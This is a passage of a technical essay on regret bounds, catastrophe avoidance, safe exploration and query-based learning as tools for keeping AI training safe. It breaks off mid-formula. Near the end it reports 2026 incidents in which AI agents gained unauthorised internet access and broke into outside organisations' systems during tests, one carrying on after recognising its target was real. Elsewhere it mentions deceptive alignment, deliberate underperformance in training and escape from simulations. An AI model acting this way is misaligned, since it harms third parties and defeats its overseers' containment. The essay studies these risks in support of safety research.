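Since no system can lose more than ρ*T*, the goal is informative only when the latency *k* is smaller than √*T*. If retraining lagged 10,000 decisions behind, the system would have to make more than 100 million decisions before the goal ruled anything out.

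For convex losses, developers can do better than the goal requires. They can run *k* copies of the learner in rotation, so that each copy receives its feedback before its next turn. Each copy makes *T*/*k* decisions with regret of about ρ√(*T*/*k*), so the total regret is about ρ√(*kT*). With a lag of 100, this reduces the $1 million to $100,000.

A system can do harm even when the stakes are low. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. AI systems could still do enormous damage there if humans did not understand the steps well enough to object. The argument above rules this out only by assuming that developers can compute the true utilities.

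### Average error and error at every stage

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) applies the low-stakes bound to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. Its developers then reset the datacentre. They train the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a simulated human judge picks the winner. Under the plan's assumptions, the trained agent is wrong in only a small fraction of cases.

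Training then continues during deployment so that the error rate never rises above a limit ε. The final step is to argue that an agent with that error rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome. Buhl and colleagues make the pessimistic assumption that every error has the worst possible result. They do not think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument of this kind, partly because nobody knows how to guarantee that a model is not deliberately avoiding good strategies during training.

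A regret bound limits the average error over the whole run, so by itself it allows the error rate to rise above ε for part of deployment. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, acknowledges that online training still permits single errors and lists holding the error rate at ε during deployment as an open problem.

### Neural networks

The proof for gradient descent does not apply to neural networks, because their losses are not convex. Christiano still expects a similar bound to hold, for what he calls heuristic reasons. If gradient descent fails to find the best possible model, this hurts aligned and unaligned systems alike, so the sensible comparison is with the best model that training can find. A satisfactory safety method also has to explain why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one, and that explanation would provide most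 of what the bound requires. He says the experiments he knows of broadly fit this picture, and that he would change his mind if new ones did not.

One reader objected that the real alternative to a trained model may be a human or a different kind of automated system, which could do better than anything training can find within one design. This objection also applies to the unsafe rival, because developers who ignore safety can choose a different architecture. Gradient descent's failures would then worsen the safe system's performance but not its rival's.

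Another difficulty is that nobody can compute the true utilities *U*ₜ exactly, since the consequences of a decision may not be clear for years. Christiano therefore settles for the weaker goal that the system do as well as the aligned model in expectation, given what people believe at the time.

The reference model *M*ₜ\* also changes from step to step, whereas standard regret bounds use a fixed reference. Christiano thinks similar methods can handle a changing one. He would also accept a bound against a single aligned model as competent as the system is at the end of training, though he expects this to be harder to prove.

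Early mistakes all count as regret when the reference is the fully trained model. Many of them don't count when the reference is *M*ₜ\*, an aligned model that knows only as much as the system knows at step *t*, because that model would make them too. Neither reference is the unsafe rival. A system could have very little regret against *M*ₜ\*, because it uses nearly all of its current ability for its users' benefit, and still learn much more slowly than the rival.

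### Credit for trivial details

Christiano found a way for a predictor to satisfy an online guarantee and still be useless. Suppose we know only that the predictor's total performance matches that of any human strategy. Suppose also that it can predict some trivial detail that looks random to people. Each time it gets the detail right, it gains a point over the humans, so it can give a completely wrong answer to an important question and still match their total.

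For example, suppose a run contains 10,000 trivial yes-or-no details and 4,000 important questions. People get half of the details and 5% of the important questions wrong, for a total of 5,000 + 200 = 5,200 errors. The predictor gets every detail right and every important question wrong, so it makes 4,000 errors. Its regret against the humans is −1,200, and anyone who looked only at the total would conclude that the predictor was better than the humans.

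He proposes fixing this by adding simple modifications of the predictor itself to the comparison class. The class could contain every strategy that humans could carry out if they could consult the predictor, or every simple formula that uses the predictor's output as an input. In the example, a human who copied the predictor's answers about the details and ignored its advice on important questions would make only 200 errors. The predictor's regret against that strategy is 3,800, so a guarantee of low regret against the larger class would rule out this behaviour.

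Christiano called the repair "an unsatisfying approach, to say the least". It still allows some extra errors, so if a guarantee permits 19 and only 19 questions matter, the predictor can get all of them wrong. The repair also works only if the class contains a strategy that can distinguish important questions from trivial ones.

If people can tell in advance which questions matter, they can instead give errors on those questions more weight. With a weight of 100 for each important error, the humans' total in the example is 5,000 + 20,000 = 25,000 and the predictor's is 400,000. The low-stakes setting similarly counts utility, so a system gains little from predicting details that nobody cares about. It also compares the system with a competitive aligned model, which would have the same unusual skills. It is therefore much harder for a system to satisfy the low-stakes bound by excelling at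 one thing while sabotaging another.

### Regret left over from training

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has often questioned Christiano's plans in detail, asked what a regret bound means for a system after deployment. His first, hopeful reading was that if the system used up its allowed regret during training, it could incur very little more afterward, whatever new cases it met.

A limit on total regret leaves room for more errors after training if a system did better during training. Suppose that a guarantee limits regret to 2√(*T* ln *N*) after any number of rounds *T*, and that the class has *N* = 1,000,000 members. The limit is 7,434 after a million rounds of training and 7,471 after another 10,000 rounds. A system that had reached the limit in training could add at most 37 to its regret over those 10,000 rounds, but a system with a regret of only 1,000 after training could add up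 to 6,471.

Christiano replied that using up the regret in training is "extremely infeasible". Developers would have to know the exact bound, which they do not, and find every mistake the model could make. Dai answered that the bound is then much less useful. A system whose regret is 1,000 below its limit could get the next 1,000 questions wrong without violating the guarantee.

Christiano agreed but said that he needs only a good average. He was thinking of checking whether another model is robust, a task that a system can attempt repeatedly. If the system fails 10% of the time, 10% of the checks fail, but the other model does not necessarily fail on 10% of its inputs. If the system could fail up to 1,000 times, developers would have to run the check 1,001 times to be sure of one good result, and he expected this to be a tiny fraction of all training. This reply is convincing for checks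 that developers can repeat before they rely on the result, but it does not help with a decision that a deployed system makes only once.

Dai then turned to competition. Christiano's plan at the time, iterated amplification, combines many calls to an existing system to produce the training signal for its successor, with human judgment at the start of the chain. If the world changes after deployment, the system may need more human feedback before it performs well again. Humans are slow compared with AI, so developers would have to either fall behind their competitors or continue with too little feedback to be safe.

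Christiano accepted that the missing regret could still be incurred in this way. He said the same is true of any machine-learning system, but that an unaligned one can learn directly from what happens in the world without waiting for human feedback. He also hoped to avoid the problem by breaking questions down until humans had to answer only very simple ones, or none at all. He put the chance of this at more than 50% if iterated amplification works at all.

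His concession affects how we should compare learning curves. In the same discussion he had pointed out that competitors will usually face the same changes in the world, which suggests that their errors will rise too. But a safe system that learns as much as its rival from each correction can still recover more slowly if its corrections arrive more slowly. Suppose that both systems need 1,000 corrections after a change, and that the rival gets 1,000 a minute from the world while the safe system gets 100 a day from human reviewers. Their learning curves are identical when plotted against data, but the rival recovers in a minute and the safe system takes ten days.

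Reviewers can save effort by judging only a random sample of decisions, but this weakens the bound. If they judge 1% of decisions, the expected regret over the whole run is 100 times the regret on the sample. For a bound that grows with √*T*, the sample's bound is one-tenth of the bound for full feedback, and multiplying it by 100 makes the overall bound ten times larger than with full feedback.

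### Bounds on every stretch of a run

A stronger type of guarantee partly addresses Dai's worry. A strongly adaptive learner has low regret on every stretch of consecutive rounds, so it cannot concentrate all the regret allowed over the whole run in one period. *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2015) gives a method that turns an ordinary low-regret learner into a strongly adaptive one for many standard problems.

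*Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) states the usual requirement that regret on a stretch of length |*I*| grow no faster than √(|*I*| ln *T*). Ignoring constants, regret on a stretch of 10,000 rounds in a run of a million is then at most about 370, whereas the ordinary bound allowed up to 6,471.

The limit needs to depend on the length of the stretch. Orabona notes that a weaker definition, with one limit for all stretches, cannot have a limit below the order of √*T*. In a run of a million rounds, such a limit would permit 1,000 consecutive failures. Even the stronger version gives no protection in the same run on stretches of up to about 13 rounds, because √(|*I*| ln *T*) is then larger than |*I*|.

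The stronger guarantee can also be impossible when gathering feedback carries a penalty. *Online Control of Unknown Time-Varying Dynamical Systems* (2022) studies this problem for a learner in a changing system, and proves that no algorithm can be strongly adaptive in that model. To do well on every short stretch, the learner would have to check for changes often, but the penalties would then add up to too much over the whole run. A safe system that depends on paid human reviewers is in a similar position, although the theorem applies only to the paper's model. An unsafe rival that gets free feedback from the world may be able to meet a guarantee that the safe system cannot.

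### Accurate reward models and bad policies

All these bounds assume that the learner receives the right score after each decision, or at least an unbiased estimate of it. In practice, developers often train a reward model to imitate human judgments and then train a policy to earn high scores from it. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, a paper from the 2025 ICML machine-learning conference, proves that checking the reward model's error on test data can be badly misleading.

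If the reward model's expected test error is low enough, any policy that could result from optimising it has low regret. But for any fixed level of test error, there are realistic data distributions for which optimising a reward model with that error can produce a policy with large regret. The paper calls this an error-regret mismatch. It arises mainly because optimisation changes which actions the policy takes, which moves it away from the cases on which developers measured the error.

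The two parts are compatible because "low enough" depends on the data. Suppose a system chooses among 1,000 replies, all equally common in the test data, with true scores between 0 and 1. The best reply has a true score of 0.9. The reward model scores every reply correctly except one, which it scores 1 instead of 0. Its average error is only 0.001, but a policy that maximises its scores will choose that reply every time and have a regret of 0.9.

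In this simple case, we can calculate how low the error must be. For the policy to prefer a reply that is worse than the best one by some amount *R*, the reward model's errors on those two replies must add up to at least *R*. If every reply makes up at least a share δ of the test data, the average error is then at least δ*R*, so

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \frac{\text{average test error}}{\delta}$$

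With δ = 0.001, an average error of 0.00005 guarantees a regret of at most 0.05. But if the worthless reply makes up only one in a million test cases, the same bad reward model has an average error of 0.000001, well below that threshold. Developers have no guarantee on regret if they set a target for test error before they know how rare the relevant cases are.

Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots. The ICML paper finds that similar problems remain with this penalty. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) describes the cause using a coverage coefficient, which measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from the reward model's training data. The bound on the resulting error combines this coefficient with the reward model's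 error on that data, and it holds only if the policy never produces anything the training data could not contain.

The standard coefficient is the squared ratio of each reply's frequency under the policy to its frequency in the training data, averaged over that data. In the example with 1,000 replies, it equals 1,000. The reward model's mean squared error is 0.001. The square root of the product of these two numbers is 1, which is exactly how much the model overrates the reply that the policy chooses.

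Collecting more labels of the same kind may not solve this. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves a regret bound that depends on how accurately developers can correct a reward model on the responses they have labelled, and on how well those responses cover what the policy might produce. More labels improve the correction, but the coverage factor can be arbitrarily large, so the paper focuses on choosing which responses to label.

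Online training helps here because it keeps collecting labels on whatever the policy currently does. Once the policy starts to give the worthless reply, that reply dominates the new data, and retraining can correct its score after about *k* decisions. In a low-stakes setting, each such loophole costs at most about ρ*k*. With the earlier figures of ρ = $10 and *k* = 100, that is $1,000 per loophole, so 50 loopholes in a reward model could cost $50,000 before developers closed them all.

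This correction works only if the people who label the replies can recognise a bad one. Christiano is sceptical of plans that train a system on questions people can answer and then trust it on questions they cannot. If nobody can produce data that separate the right answer from the answer people would give, nobody can test which one the system has learned. If the labellers also overrate the worthless reply, retraining will keep rewarding it, and the measured regret will stay low because it depends on their scores.

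## When an early mistake cannot be undone

Retraining can close a loophole in a reward model only if the system and its developers can still recover. Some mistakes lead to a trap, a state from which no later action can recover the lost value. A single trap is enough to invalidate the regret bounds that hold in the low-stakes setting.

### Two ramps

A warehouse robot carries parcels down one of two ramps in each round. The old ramp always earns half a point. Nobody has used the new ramp. In a good world it is a shortcut that earns a full point every time, and in a bad world it ends in a pit, where the robot earns nothing for the rest of the run. The robot can only find out which world it is in by trying the new ramp.

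Say the robot first tries it in round *m* of a run of *T* rounds. In the good world, the best policy uses the new ramp from the start, so the robot loses half a point in each of the *m* − 1 rounds before it tries. In the bad world, the best policy never leaves the old ramp, so the robot loses half a point in every round from *m* onwards. Even if it makes no other mistakes, its regret in the two worlds adds up to

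$$\frac{m-1}{2} + \frac{T-m+1}{2} = \frac{T}{2}$$

whatever *m* is. Choosing *m* at random does not help, because the two worlds look identical until the robot tries the ramp, so it must choose *m* in the same way in both. Every learner therefore has an expected regret of at least *T*/4 in one of the worlds, which is 250,000 points over a million rounds. Its average loss per round cannot shrink to zero in both.

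If the robot could climb straight out of the pit, trying the new ramp in the first round would lose it half a point in the bad world and nothing in the good one. It can't, so the same decision loses it 500,000 points.

An unsafe rival that learns by trying everything would try the new ramp at once. In the good world it would earn a full point per round from the start, so a safe learner held to curve parity would also have to try the ramp in the first round, and in the bad world that learner would fall into the pit. Looser standards let the safe learner wait. If we count lost points instead of errors, cumulative parity with an allowance of 1,000 points gives it until round 2,001, and final error parity gives it until the last round. But a learner that can learn only from its own trials must still risk the pit eventually to match the rival in the good world. The extra time helps only if the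 learner can find out about the ramp in some other way, such as by running a simulation or asking somebody who knows.

Trying the ramp may still be a reasonable gamble. If there were a 1% chance that the world was bad, a robot that tried the ramp immediately would lose an average of 5,000 points over a million rounds, while one that never tried it would lose an average of 495,000. Most of us would still object if people were working at the bottom of the pit. A points total can't reflect that objection unless somebody decides how many points a life is worth.

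### Scoring catastrophes separately

Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* scores a learner on the probability that it causes a catastrophe and on its total reward provided that it doesn't. The learner goes through a series of episodes, each producing a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of what the learner observed and did. During training, developers can ask an "oracle", such as a quality-assurance analyst, whether a transcript is catastrophic, but there is no time to ask during a real episode. The oracle can also judge invented transcripts, so training can begin before any real episodes.

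Christiano assumes that some policies never produce a catastrophic transcript, whatever happens in the world. He asks the learner to do as well as the best of the policies in the comparison class that never make a catastrophic decision, which is a weaker target than the best policy overall. If falling into the pit is a catastrophe and a policy has to be safe in both worlds, the only policy left is to stay on the old ramp. A robot that does this has no regret, although in the good world it earns half as much as the rival. A learner that meets Christiano's target can therefore fall far behind an unsafe rival, depending on how much of the rival's success comes from lucky gambles.

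The batch version of the problem does not penalize catastrophes during training. It fits well with requiring a safe AI to match only the unsafe learner's final error rate, but it makes sense only if a catastrophe in training harms nobody.

With unlimited access to the oracle, developers could "harden" any competent learner before each episode. They would run it in every possible environment, add any catastrophic transcript they found to the training data with a reward of −1, and then start the search again. The number of catastrophes they would have to find is at most the time the learner needs to learn the best catastrophe-free policy, plus the number of episodes. Because the learner would make its worst mistakes in hypothetical environments, its real learning curve could begin without them.

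Searching every environment is infeasible because their number grows exponentially with the length of an episode. If an environment sends the learner one of two signals at each of 100 steps, there are about 10³⁰ possible sequences. A computer checking a billion sequences per second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all.

Christiano instead proposes adversarial training, in which a second AI system acts as the environment and tries to provoke a catastrophe. Each catastrophe it provokes becomes a training example for both systems, and a real episode starts only after the adversary has failed a set number of times in a row. This is a much weaker test. A learner with a one-in-1,000 chance of failing under each attack would survive 1,000 attacks 37% of the time, and would then cause about 1,000 catastrophes in a million equally difficult real episodes.

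Christiano did not think the approach could work on its own but hoped to combine it with other techniques. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* presents ways to estimate the probability of rare failures without running the network on particular inputs. It describes deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training while pursuing other goals, as an especially dangerous case where adversarial training might fail.

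A human may not be an adequate oracle, because a powerful system might do something catastrophic that looks harmless to a person. Christiano therefore thinks the oracle should generally be a team of humans and AI systems that is more competent than the system in training. Unlike developers of the unsafe rival, developers of a safe system would need such a team before they could harden their system.

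### What counts as the learner's fault

In the comments on *Learning with catastrophes*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah objected that Christiano's assumption about safe policies is strong. If the world can do anything computable and the oracle judges only by outcomes, then for every outcome the oracle would call a catastrophe, some possible world produces it no matter what the learner does, so no policy is safe. Developers must either limit what the world can do or find an oracle that also considers whether the learner acted badly.

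Another commenter pointed out that Christiano had covered this. His oracle should call a transcript catastrophic only if the learner made a catastrophically bad decision in a situation that we have a right to expect it to handle. Shah replied that this changes the goal to avoiding only the catastrophes the learner could have foreseen. The commenter answered that a system told to prevent every catastrophe would spend much of its effort guarding against disasters and neglect its main task. They eventually agreed that the post should have stated what the oracle has to be able to judge.

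The result for the robot then depends on whether the oracle classifies stepping onto an untested ramp as a bad decision. If it does, the robot can't try the ramp even in the good world, and the rival stays ahead. Otherwise, the robot can fall into the pit without the fall counting as a failure.

Shah also doubted at first that developers need to explicitly train systems to avoid catastrophes. He thought a corrigible system, meaning one that helps people oversee and correct it, would know enough to avoid them even if it wasn't very capable. Wei Dai replied that a system could look corrigible on its training data and still do something malign after deployment, so developers might need this training to make a system corrigible. Shah accepted this argument.

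### Bandits with catastrophes

Follow-up work on Christiano's problem used bandit models. In one model, the learner first explores while catastrophes do no harm, either because they happen in a simulator or because human overseers only evaluate them. It then commits to a single arm. A catastrophe counts as a loss perhaps a million times the largest possible reward, so even a very rare one matters.

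An ordinary bandit algorithm needs a number of trials that grows with the square of that loss. With ten arms, an error tolerance of 0.1, 95% confidence and a hidden constant of 1, it needs about 3 × 10¹⁵ trials. The learner needs far fewer if it can roughly guess which cases are catastrophic and tests itself mainly on those. If its guess gives every dangerous case at least a tenth of that case's true share of the risk, the same formula with a capped penalty gives about 430,000 trials. A learner without such a guess gets no benefit, and a good guess may be very hard to obtain for every arm and every kind of case.

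A second model drops the separate exploration phase and lets an opponent choose the cases. In each round, the learner either explores, observing the reward and the risk but earning nothing, or deploys its choice, earning a reward but learning nothing. Over *T* rounds, both its regret and its number of exploration rounds grow roughly as *T* to the power 5/6, however large the loss from a catastrophe is. Ignoring constants, the learner would explore in 10% of a million rounds, or 1% of a trillion. The proof requires an arm that is always safe, and estimates of risk that are never too low and not much too high overall. A robot that can stand still has a safe arm, but a self-driving car in moving traffic may not.

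Both models prevent real-world catastrophes by letting the learner make its catastrophic mistakes elsewhere. According to the original proposal, the exploration phase would no longer be valid if the system could escape from its simulation.

### Counting unsafe events during training

The field of safe exploration studies how systems can learn by trial and error without doing too much harm on the way. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any. The accompanying paper by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced 18 simulated tasks in which a robot must reach a goal, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards.

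In "Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning", Ray, Achiam and Amodei scored each learner on its final reward, its final number of unsafe events per episode, and its average rate of unsafe events throughout training. They expected that developers would increasingly train systems in the real world when simulators were not good enough, so accidents early in training would count.

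In the results, PPO and TRPO are standard algorithms that ignore safety. At every update, CPO recalculates how strongly to enforce the safety limit. The "penalty" versions raise the penalty for unsafe events while the learner is over the limit and lower it once the learner is back under. All figures are relative to PPO.

| Learner | Final reward | Final excess over the safety limit | Rate of unsafe events in training |
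|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| TRPO with penalty | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| PPO with penalty | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The learners that ended up close to the safety limit had a final reward only a quarter to a third of PPO's. Some loss was probably inevitable, since a robot takes longer to drive around obstacles than through them, but the figures do not show how much. These are also early algorithms. The last column is discouraging too. Even the safest learners had about a quarter as many unsafe events in training as PPO did, because they learned to avoid hazards largely by running into them.

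Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the rate over all of training, like any average, can hide variation. A learner that swings between safe and unsafe behaviour can have the same rate as a steady one, and a long run can lower the rate of a learner that started out very unsafe. A rate is also the wrong measure for a catastrophe, because one fatal accident in ten million steps gives a rate of only 0.00001%.

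They also reject the idea that a learner is safe if it never does anything it can't reverse. That rule forbids good irreversible actions along with bad ones. Under it, a surgeon couldn't remove a tumour and a robot couldn't cook an egg. Avoiding traps means avoiding irreversible losses, so the learner has to know something about which outcomes are losses.

### A floor under the running total

Some learners can be guaranteed never to fall too far behind a policy that developers already trust. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff et al., 2016) describes a company whose website earns a steady income. Its manager wants to experiment with new designs but must never let income fall more than 10% below what the current design would earn. A standard bandit algorithm might break this limit in its first few days, because it experiments most when it has the least data.

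Let *μ*₀ be the average reward of the current design, *μ*(*s*) the average reward of whichever design the learner picks in round *s*, and *α* the share of income the manager is willing to lose. The constraint is

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} \mu(s) \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\, t \quad \text{for every } t$$

Wu and colleagues treat the amount by which the left side exceeds the right as a budget. If the current design earns 0.5 per round and *α* is 0.1, each round with that design adds 0.05 to the budget, and one trial of a worthless design uses up 0.45. The learner can therefore run one such trial after every nine rounds with the current design. Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, experiments whenever a cautious estimate of the budget is large enough to cover the trial, and otherwise uses the current design.

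With *K* alternative designs and *n* rounds, its regret is with high probability at most of order

$$\sqrt{nKL} + \frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0}$$

where *L* grows only logarithmically with *n*. A standard algorithm without the constraint has a bound of the same order as the first term alone, so the second term is the price of the constraint. For four alternatives and a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the first term is 2,000 and the second is 80. The second term barely changes as the run gets longer. A cruder method, which sticks to the current design until it has saved enough to experiment freely, multiplies the first term by 1/(*αμ*₀) instead, which gives 40,000.

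Conservative UCB starts out safer than an unrestricted learner but takes longer to find the best design, because it can't experiment as often. It may well fail curve parity during that delay. But its long-run performance is nearly as good, and the loss from the delay fits within a modest allowance under cumulative parity. So when a company can absorb the mistakes, a learner can be careful throughout learning with only a small total loss.

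Wu and colleagues also compare a floor that applies throughout the run with one that applies only at the end. In the worst case, applying the floor only in the last round reduces regret by at most logarithmic factors. In their simulations, though, an algorithm with only the final constraint did very well on regret because it could experiment early, and it broke the floor in early rounds. The worst-case theory therefore understates what a developer gains by ignoring the early part of the run.

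A compromise between these two is to require the learner to be above the floor only at set checkpoints. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) tests such a learner. It sometimes fell below the floor between checkpoints, while learners that had to respect the floor at every step never did but earned somewhat less reward.

The extra loss from staying safe also depends on what the learner can see. If it finds out how every option would have done, as a weather forecaster does, it can stay within a constant distance of a trusted option with almost no extra loss. If an opponent chooses the rewards, the best bound Wu and colleagues prove includes an extra loss proportional to 1/(*αμ*₀)², which is 1,600 instead of 80 in the example. They do not know whether a better algorithm could avoid this.

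None of these methods protects a learner from a trap. In a bandit problem, the learner can always return to the trusted option and rebuild its budget. Suppose the warehouse robot's floor is 90% of the old ramp's income, and it earns 500 points in 1,000 rounds on that ramp. Its budget is then 50 points, enough for one trial of the new ramp. If it falls into the pit in round 1,001, it cannot return to the old ramp and its total stays at 500. The budget only delays the failure until round 1,112, when the floor rises above that total.

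*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) deals with problems where actions change the learner's situation. Switching back to the trusted policy in these problems may not add to the budget immediately, because the learner may be in a situation that the trusted policy would never have reached. A learner that satisfies the constraint on long-run averages can still do badly for a while, depending on where it starts and what happens to it.

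### Test environments that leaked

Developers have usually avoided these difficulties by letting AI systems make mistakes in a sealed environment. In 2026, AI agents at two leading companies reached computer systems outside the environments meant to contain them.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company began training several research models with reinforcement learning in May and June. Some agents obtained internet access during training that OpenAI had not given them. In July, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained a limited amount of private data. An update to OpenAI's first public statement (2026) adds that the models used four accounts on four other services.

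After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations in six of these runs. In the most serious case, the models reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, which would satisfy almost any bound on average error.

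Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. One model carried on after recognising that its target was real, one talked itself out of the correct conclusion, and the newest stopped. Anthropic warns against reading much into three cases. But the cases suggest that assuming mistakes in a test are harmless can mislead the system as well as its developers, because a system that wrongly believes it is in a test may do things it would otherwise avoid. OpenAI has reported that a similar mistake at an outside testing company gave its models access to the public internet.

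The break-ins happened during evaluations, not training, so they are only indirect evidence about learning curves. The unintended internet access in OpenAI's training runs is more direct evidence. OpenAI also found that attempts to probe the environment's limits became more common over one of these runs and that training had reinforced them, which may have contributed to what happened in July. In Christiano's hardening procedure, somebody notices each catastrophe and gives it a reward of −1. But if nobody notices a mistake and it earns a reward, the system learns to repeat it.

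The mistakes also delayed the companies' training. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic wanted time to add real-time monitoring and make its test environments more secure. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it trains its more capable models to use tools.

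Neither company has reported anything close to a catastrophe in Christiano's sense, and most training runs presumably harm nobody. But a developer who wants to score a system only on its final error rate has to show that its earlier errors stayed inside the training environment. This becomes harder as systems get better at breaking into other computers.

European regulators may have to decide whether such errors break the law. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission says it has only requested information and is assessing the replies. The EU's AI Act exempts research, but Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during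 internal research. Legal experts have questioned whether the Act reaches that far. If it does, a mistake in a test environment could cost a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales.

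## Replacing mistakes with requests for help

A learner can avoid a mistake by asking somebody what to do instead of acting, which researchers call making a query. Suppose an unsafe rival would make ten mistakes while learning a task. A safe learner that queried on exactly those ten occasions, and otherwise did what the rival does, would learn just as fast without making any mistakes. But it would have to know in advance when the rival would be wrong.

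### Learners that may never be wrong

In *Knows What It Knows* (2008), Li, Littman and Walsh proposed a model of learning that forbids wrong answers. In each round the learner must either answer correctly or say "I don't know", and it then finds out the right answer. They had reinforcement learning partly in mind, because a reinforcement learner's actions affect which examples it sees next.

The simplest method starts with a finite set *H* of candidate rules, one of which is always right. The learner answers only when all the surviving rules agree. Otherwise it makes a query, and the true answer eliminates at least one rule. It is never wrong, and it makes at most |*H*| − 1 queries, or 1,023 if there are 1,024 rules. On the same problem, Halving, which follows the majority of the surviving rules, makes no queries and at most 10 mistakes.

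The learner sometimes needs all 1,023 requests for help. In an example from *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010), exactly one of 1,024 parcels contains a bomb, and each rule names a different parcel. A rival that calls every parcel safe makes one mistake. A learner that may never be wrong has to ask about every new parcel until it finds the bomb. In the worst case, it asks about 1,023 harmless parcels, all of which the rival would have judged correctly, and then knows without asking that the last one is dangerous.

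So the learner can't save queries by asking only where the rival would err. Before each answer arrives, the current parcel looks exactly like the one the rival gets wrong, and that single mistake causes the explosion.

Whether the queries are worth making depends on how bad a query is compared with a mistake. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes *knows what it knows* learning as the case where a wrong answer has infinite loss and an abstention has finite loss. If a mistake's loss is also finite, we can compare the two limits directly. For 1,024 rules, making 1,023 queries is better than making 10 mistakes if the loss from a query is less than about a hundredth of the loss from a mistake.

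The method also assumes that one of the candidate rules is exactly right. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK Learning and Efficient Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, dropped that assumption and found that learning can become substantially slower, even on simple problems.

### Allowing a few mistakes

A small number of permitted mistakes can save a great many queries. Sayedi and colleagues prove that a learner allowed *k* mistakes needs at most

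$$(k+1)\,|H|^{1/(k+1)}$$

queries. For 1,024 rules, one permitted mistake reduces the limit from 1,023 queries to 64. A second reduces it to 30, and with four it is 20. With ten permitted mistakes, the learner can simply use halving and make no queries at all.

Allowing one mistake saves so many queries because the learner can use a threshold of 32, the square root of 1,024. If fewer than 32 surviving rules disagree with the majority, the learner answers with the majority. Otherwise it makes a query, which eliminates at least 32 rules whichever answer is right, so it makes at most 32 queries before its mistake. After a mistake, the right rule must be in the minority, so fewer than 32 rules remain and the learner can finish by asking whenever the remaining rules disagree. Sayedi and colleagues point out that this is the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall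 when you have two eggs to break. A slightly better threshold reduces the limit on total queries to about 45.

This doesn't help with the parcels, because only one rule ever disagrees with the majority. The learner therefore calls every parcel safe and makes its permitted mistake on the bomb.

The exchange is much better for some structured problems. Suppose that a guest is allergic to some of 100 ingredients, and a dish makes her ill if it contains at least one of them. A standard learner could make 100 mistakes. Sayedi and colleagues give a method that sorts the ingredients into harmful, harmless and unknown:

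- If a dish contains a known harmful ingredient, the learner warns her.
- If all the ingredients are known to be harmless, it calls the dish safe.
- If exactly one ingredient is unknown and the rest are harmless, it makes a query, which settles that ingredient.
- If two or more are unknown, it warns her. If the dish turns out to be fine, all of them must be harmless.

Each mistake therefore clears at least two ingredients, so the learner can make at most 50 mistakes. A learner that makes *M* mistakes makes at most 100 − 2*M* queries. Every mistake is a false alarm, because the learner calls a dish safe only when it is certain, so the guest may miss some good dinners but never falls ill. When one kind of error is much worse than the other, a learner may be able to ask rarely and still never make the worse kind.

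### Copying a demonstrator

These learners find out the right answer in every round, and their answers don't change what happens next. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) study a harder problem in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their imitator tries to act as a human demonstrator would, in a world that never resets, and it learns only from the actions the demonstrator takes when asked. The demonstrator may also behave randomly, so one surprising action doesn't rule out a model of her.

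The imitator starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator and a prior probability for each. It updates these probabilities whenever she acts. At each step it ranks the models and keeps every model whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it. Then, for each possible action, it takes the lowest probability that any of these top models gives. It acts with those probabilities and makes a query with whatever probability is left over:

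$$\theta = 1 - \sum_{a} \min_{\pi \,\in\, \text{top models}} \pi(a)$$

For example, if one model assigns a 70% chance to the demonstrator going left and 30% to her going right, and another assigns 90% and 10%, the imitator goes left 70% of the time, goes right 10% of the time, and asks for help 20% of the time. If a third model assigns a 100% chance to her going right, the minimum for "left" falls to zero and the imitator asks 90% of the time.

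As long as the true model is among the top models, the imitator never chooses an action by itself more often than the demonstrator would. When it asks for help, she chooses. The total probability of any action is therefore at most 1 + θ times what it would be if she were in control, so it can at most double, and an action she would never take has probability zero.

Let *w* be the prior probability of the true model. Cohen and colleagues prove that this model stays among the top models forever with probability at least 1 − α/*w*. They also limit the queries. If *A* is the set of actions and θₜ is the probability of a query at step *t*, then

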